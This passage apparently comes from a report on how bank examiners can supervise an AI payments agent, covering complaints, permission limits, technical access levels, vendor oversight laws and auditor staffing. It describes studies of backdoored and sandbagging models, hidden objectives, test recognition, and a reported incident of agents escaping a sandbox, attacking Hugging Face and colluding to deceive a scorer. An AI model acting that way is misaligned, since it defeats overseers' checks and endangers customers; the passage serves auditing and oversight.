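Complaints and reversals come from outside the agent, so they can reveal faults that its own records leave out. A reversal is any decision that staff later undo, such as a refused payment they release after the customer calls. If reversals rise from 40 to 120 a month while the agent gets faster, the bank may have a target that rewards haste. The examiner should read some of the reversals before concluding this, since a new team may just be correcting more errors.

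As with fraud claims, the number of complaints doesn't show how often faults occur. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving AI agents. About 43% described overeager agents that did more than the user wanted, and 6% described reward hacking. The difference may partly reflect what users notice. A customer can see that a payment was refused but not that the agent ignored the account history, and one who received a false message may not know there is anything to complain about.

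### Whether behaviour within limits is enough

Some would argue that supervisors don't need to know an agent's goal. Bank examiners check what a clerk can do and has done, and have never had to establish the clerk's motives. If the permission layer holds the payments agent to $10,000 a payment and $5 million a day, those limits apply whatever the agent's goal is. Even Arike and colleagues, who set out to study goals, measured only behaviour and made no claims about the models' internal workings. Huyut cites a 2026 paper by Akhtyamov that treats the software around the model as the part of a credit system that can be supervised.

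This view is useful because it focuses the examiner on things a generalist can check and avoids a debate about whether software can have goals the way people do. It also suits the higher bar for formal findings, since a missing limit is much easier to prove than a wrong goal.

The main objection is that an agent can do harm without exceeding any limit. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent may take an unexpected action in pursuit of its assigned goal and create vulnerabilities that are difficult to spot in real time. If the payments agent wrongly released 1,000 payments a quarter, averaging $2,000 each, customers would lose $2 million a quarter without setting off any alarm based on the limits. Tighter limits would reduce the damage, but the agent is useless to the bank if it can't release any payments.

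The limits may also fail. Faisal recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. A payments agent with five tools has far fewer opportunities, but the incident shows that an agent trying to game a measure may also break a limit.

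The examiner should first check the limits on the agent, then work out how much harm it could do within them. If the potential harm is small, a sample of past decisions may be enough. If it is $2 million a quarter, the bank also needs tests with unfamiliar cases and a measure that doesn't reward the wrong behaviour.

The difference between past behaviour and goals matters most when a bank wants to give its agent more freedom. Suppose the payments bank proposes to raise the limit from $10,000 to $100,000 because the agent has made few mistakes in a year. The agent's record covers only smaller payments, and a higher limit would attract fraudsters who prepare more carefully. The bank could first raise the limit to $20,000, have people approve every payment above $10,000 for a month, and compare their decisions with the agent's before raising it further.

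## What needs technical access, and who can get it

Most of the checks so far need only the bank's staff, systems and records. But the payments agent runs on a vendor's model, and some claims about the agent depend on how that model works internally or how the vendor trained it. To check those claims, an examiner needs technical access, which the bank usually can't provide because it doesn't have it either.

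### Five levels of access

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training. When the model processes a text, it calculates further numbers, called activations, in a series of layers between the input and the output. Any customer can see the output. An outsider needs the developer's permission to study the weights and activations, unless the developer has published the model.

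| Access | A claim about the payments agent that it makes checkable | Who can usually grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Running one's own queries on the model | It recognises a worried relative as a sign of vulnerability in at least 95% of 500 differently worded notes. | The bank, through its account with the vendor |
| Testing the whole agent with its tools | It still escalates the case when the warning is in an old note that it has to fetch. | The bank |
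| Reading the configuration and full logs | Every case last quarter ran on the model version that the bank had tested. | The bank, though the vendor may hold some logs |
| Inspecting the model's internals | The model processes test customers and real customers in the same way. | The vendor |
| Seeing the training data and methods | The vendor never rewarded the model for finishing tasks quickly. | The vendor |

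Specialists can only partly check the claim about the model's internals, because they can find a difference but can't prove that none exists. Access to the model also doesn't replace access to the agent. A specialist who studied the weights for a month would still not know that the account-history tool leaves out staff notes for payments of $5,000 or less.

Researchers often describe access in terms borrowed from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds. Black-box access means sending inputs to a system and reading its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer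 built and deployed the system, including training data, source code and internal test results.

### The argument for looking inside

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Queries produce evidence about the specific system, work with any type of model, and can cover situations that haven't happened yet. The paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice is too strong when an agent may recognise a test, or when a vendor might give examiners a different version from the one its customers use.

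Casper and colleagues argue that the minimum access, querying a model and reading its answers, isn't enough for an audit. A model has so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can't tell whether a good answer came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

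More queries help find some faults but not others. If the payments model mishandles one case in 1,000, 100 random queries have about a 10% chance of including a mishandled case, while 10,000 are almost certain to include one. But suppose somebody trained the model to approve any payment whose reference contains a secret code of eight capital letters and digits. There are about 2.8 trillion such codes (36^8), and trying them all at 1,000 queries a second would take 89 years.

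With white-box access, specialists can calculate which changes to an input would most affect the output, and use this to search for harmful inputs more efficiently. They can also look for suspicious patterns in the model's activations, or train it a little further to see whether a hidden ability appears. None of these methods is certain to find the secret code, but the training data might contain it.

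Developers resist this access because it could expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis on the model without copying its weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room, under legal duties of confidentiality. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but some later experiments give it limited support.

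### Searching for planted objectives and behaviours

The best-known evidence that access matters is an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model with a hidden objective, which was to behave in ways it had learned that automatic scoring systems wrongly reward. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send queries to the model, did not.

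*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites the game as a direct comparison of levels of access. The comparison is small, since only one team worked with queries alone, and that team might have failed for other reasons. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the outcome also doesn't show which an auditor needs more.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that had a much worse outcome. It concerned sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

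Another team, of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models, and could study outputs, try different prompts and analyse activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, and mislabelled all three that weren't sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

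Analysing activations correctly pointed to one of the sandbaggers but also raised false alarms about honest models. Training was more useful. A single correct answer as a training example restored every sandbagger's full performance. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

The models in this game were built to fool investigators, and a payments vendor has little reason to build one that does. The false accusations are still relevant to an examiner. If a specialist's tool flags the payments agent's model as possibly concealing something, the examiner should ask how often the tool also flags models known to be honest.

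In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an automated investigator, which let them test far more models. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as successful if any guess was right.

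| What the investigator could use | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that changes activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tool needed no access to the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write the openings of texts, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to investigate, but often made results worse for the harder ones. Sometimes the investigator got good evidence from a tool but failed to draw the right conclusion.

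These results are compatible with those of the 2025 game, in which human teams also had the training data. They suggest that access to a model's internals is of little use without the skill to interpret them. A supervisor without specialists who have that skill might gain more by asking the vendor to let it run many queries, including unusual ones that the vendor's ordinary chat service doesn't permit.

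Goyal and colleagues measured this trade-off directly. They varied how many of a model's layers an auditor could see, how many queries it could send, and how large a neural network it could train to analyse the results. They did this for three tasks:

- **Measuring bias.** To estimate how differently a model treats two groups, extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the layers.
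- **Detecting swapped answers.** To find out whether a developer had replaced the model's real response with its response to another input, access to the layers was decisive.
- **Detecting lies.** Seeing one hidden layer was crucial, while more queries and computing power helped modestly. For kinds of lies that the auditor hadn't trained on, seeing more layers didn't always help.

The bias and swapped-answer tasks used more than 3,000 small models that the researchers trained themselves, so the exact trade-offs won't apply to a payments agent. An examiner can still use the same reasoning when negotiating with a vendor. The examiner should ask for more queries to check whether the agent overlooks older customers more often than younger ones, but more queries won't settle whether the vendor is showing examiners answers from a different model.

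### What METR could not rule out

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used material the public can't see to review Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend, so Anthropic's claim is similar to a bank's claim about goal adherence.

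The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The unpublished examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

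Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Some of the doubts also appear in Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026), which lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

More access doesn't necessarily lead to a firmer conclusion. According to the Japanese news report *Anthropic gives six people at the evaluator METR employee-level access* (Akinai, 2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same use of internal tools and systems as its own risk team. Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR saw extensive private data for that assessment, but much of it had several plausible interpretations,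 and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly mixed conclusion, agreeing that the catastrophic risk was low but finding it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily judge the broader assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A bank that receives such a report from its vendor has to rely largely on the evaluator's reputation.

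A company with full logs can also miss incidents if it doesn't search the right ones. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, which found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A bank examiner who asks for the complete log instead of the bank's summary may prompt the bank to discover similar gaps.

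A more basic problem, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that AI companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A bank examiner has an easier task, because a payments agent does one job and the bank can make specific claims about it. But if the bank's claim includes "the vendor's model is safe", that part is as hard to verify as Cotra describes.

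### Whose powers reach the vendor

The payments bank's contract with the vendor may entitle the bank to notice of changes and a summary of the vendor's tests, but probably not to the weights or training data. The examiner has a right to see all the bank's records, but the bank has no records of the weights or training data. Several laws let public authorities approach vendors directly.

| Law or regime | What it allows | Main limit for examining the payments agent |
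|---|---|---|
| US Bank Service Company Act | Federal bank regulators may examine services that another company performs for a bank | May not extend to how a developer trained a general-purpose model |
| UK regime for critical third parties | Financial regulators may set rules for designated providers, demand information and investigate | Covers only providers that the Treasury has designated |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | European financial authorities may inspect critical technology providers and issue recommendations | Covers only designated providers, and concentrates on reliable service |
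| EU AI Act | The European Commission may evaluate general-purpose models | Examines the model, not the bank's agent |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must have annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | Audits the developer, not the bank's agent |

The American power is useful for questions about the service a bank receives. An OCC examiner could ask the payments vendor how it decides when to replace a model and whether it tells every bank. Access to training data would be harder to justify, because the vendor could argue that it trained the model for all its customers and that training isn't a service to the bank.

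Credit union examiners have less access. Their agency, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), has no authority to examine technology providers, even though credit unions increasingly rely on them for AI, according to a May 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO had earlier recommended that Congress consider granting this authority, but Congress had not done so by February 2025. The NCUA instead publishes resources to help credit unions assess AI vendors. If a credit union used the same payments agent, its examiner would depend on what the vendor was willing to tell the credit union.

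The British and European regimes for technology providers cover only designated companies. The first EU list, from November 2025, named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A bank might use a model through a designated cloud company even though the model's developer isn't designated. The authorities could then inspect the computers that run the model but might learn little about how the developer trained it.

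The EU AI Act allows closer examination of the model itself. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. One evaluation could benefit thousands of banks. But the Commission isn't a bank supervisor and has little reason to test whether a model detects that a customer is frightened.

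The same is probably true of the Illinois audits, which Morrison Foerster describes as the first any state has required of large frontier developers. Laws on frontier AI mostly address very severe harm, so even a serious incident may fall outside them. Goyal and colleagues write that the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't trigger mandatory reporting in California because the state's definition of a critical incident is too narrow.

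The only outside investigation of that breach shows how limited access can be without strong legal powers. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report. A bank supervisor that relied on a vendor's goodwill might get similar terms.

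### Who could do the work

Legal access helps only if the supervisor can find people who know how to use it. The five main candidates each have a weakness.

| Who | Skill | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's own specialists | Know banking and the law, but few are likely to be experts on model internals | High | Salaries every year, however many models need examining |
| Commissioned experts | Can be chosen to suit the task | Lower if they also work for AI developers | High for each job, though the bank may have to pay |
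| Joint teams from several supervisors | Combine scarce specialists | High | Shared, but slow to organise |
| AI security institutes | Strong on models, weaker on payments | Independent of banks, but often reliant on developers' cooperation | Public money, with many competing demands |
| Private auditors | Varies, with no settled standard | Lower if the vendor pays or controls publication | The bank or vendor usually pays |

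Commissioning an outside expert is a practical choice for a single difficult question. British financial regulators can already require a firm to pay for a report by such an expert, known as a skilled person. The regulator can approve or choose the expert, which makes the report more independent than one the firm commissions itself.

Joint teams make more sense for questions about a widely used model. The team in the sandbagging game spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 per model. If supervisors examined the same vendor's model separately at 100 banks for 48 person-hours each, they would spend 4,800 person-hours. A joint team could spend 480 person-hours on the model, ten times as many as each separate examination, and still use only a tenth of the total. Supervisors would still have to check each bank's instructions, tools and permissions, but generalists can do most of that.

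One outside group can work with several competing developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But these companies had agreed to take part, and a supervisor may most need access to a company that refuses.

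Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few evaluators who work inside developers and see a great deal, and many independent auditors who see less. Evaluators who depend on a developer for office space and continued access may hesitate to criticise it, while independent auditors may lack the evidence to do so accurately. Supervisors could use both, by asking independent auditors to repeat the inside evaluators' tests that only require querying the system.

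Public evidence about supervisors' skills is mostly indirect. American regulators told the GAO they would typically review AI as part of broader examinations of safety and soundness, information technology or legal compliance, according to Orrick's *GAO Report Reveals How Financial Institutions (And Their Regulators) Are Using AI* (2025). The first person to examine an AI agent will therefore often have no training in machine learning.

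Surveys suggest that supervisors have less experience with AI than the firms they oversee. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* draws on 628 financial institutions, AI vendors and authorities in 151 jurisdictions. Of the 130 regulators surveyed, 40% were still exploring how to use AI and 2% had reached the most advanced stage, according to FStech's *Regulators lag behind FSIs in AI adoption, report finds*. Among financial firms, 40% had reached one of the two most advanced stages.

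Separate research similarly found that only 2% of supervisory authorities had put generative AI into widespread use, according to S&P Global's *Daily Update* (2026). S&P Global attributes the gap between supervisors and firms partly to shortages of data and talent. These figures measure supervisors' own use of AI. An agency that uses little AI could still employ excellent examiners of it, but its staff would have had less practice with the technology.

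Supervisors may not know which vendors to examine. Only 24% of authorities in the Cambridge survey collected data on how the industry was adopting AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years, according to The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*. Collecting banks' inventories in a common format would take little effort as a first step. If the inventories showed that 60 banks used the same model for payments, the supervisor would have a good reason to send specialists to the model's vendor.

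### When access is refused or settles nothing

A vendor may refuse access to protect trade secrets, so a refusal isn't evidence that its model is faulty. The bank's claim remains unverified, though, and the examiner can ask how much harm would follow if it were false. The bank can then reduce that harm or find other evidence.

If nobody can check whether the payments agent's model contains a secret code that makes it approve fraudulent payments, the bank could **narrow the agent's permissions** by reducing its limit from $10,000 to $1,000 per payment. If 60% of held payments are for $1,000 or less, the agent would still decide about 900 of its 1,500 daily cases and could release at most $900,000 a day from them. People would have to decide the other 600, which at five minutes each would take 50 hours a day, or about seven reviewers.

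A fraudster who knew the code would probably send money to a new payee. The bank could keep the $10,000 limit but let the agent release no more than $500,000 a day to new payees, and send anything above that to reviewers. This would disrupt ordinary payments less than lowering the limit on every payment, but it would also do less to contain a fault that affected existing payees. The overall cap of $5 million a day would still apply to payments to existing payees.

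**The examiner can ask the bank to obtain the evidence.** The bank chose the vendor, so it can negotiate for what the examiner needs, such as a fixed model version, a larger allowance of test queries or an independent evaluator's report. If the vendor refuses, the bank could use a model with published weights, which specialists could inspect, though its training data might remain secret. The bank could also have a model from a different developer check every release above $1,000. A secret code planted in one model would probably not work on the other, but both might overlook the same unfamiliar fraud.

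A small bank has little bargaining power over a large AI developer. If the bank's supervisor insisted on access to the model's internals, the bank might have to give up its agent while a larger competitor kept an identical one. Banks could negotiate as a group, or the supervisor could let the small bank accept tighter limits on its agent instead of producing the evidence.

The higher bar for formal findings may prevent an American examiner from insisting on any of these measures. A calculation of what the agent could release supports a finding better than the vendor's refusal does. The bank may also prefer tighter limits to a long dispute over access that neither it nor the examiner can obtain.

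The argument that persuaded METR about Anthropic's models depended mainly on what the models were unable to do. A bank that relies on limits is making the same kind of argument, and has to make it again whenever it raises a limit, adds a tool or connects the agent to another system.

Financial limits do little to protect vulnerable customers, but the bank can send their cases to staff instead of the model. If 8% of held payments come from customers with a recent staff note on their account, ordinary software could send all 120 of those cases a day to a person. At five minutes each, they would take ten hours, or about two reviewers' time. The bank would no longer need to know whether the model interprets the notes in those cases correctly, but it would still need to look for vulnerable customers whose accounts have no note.
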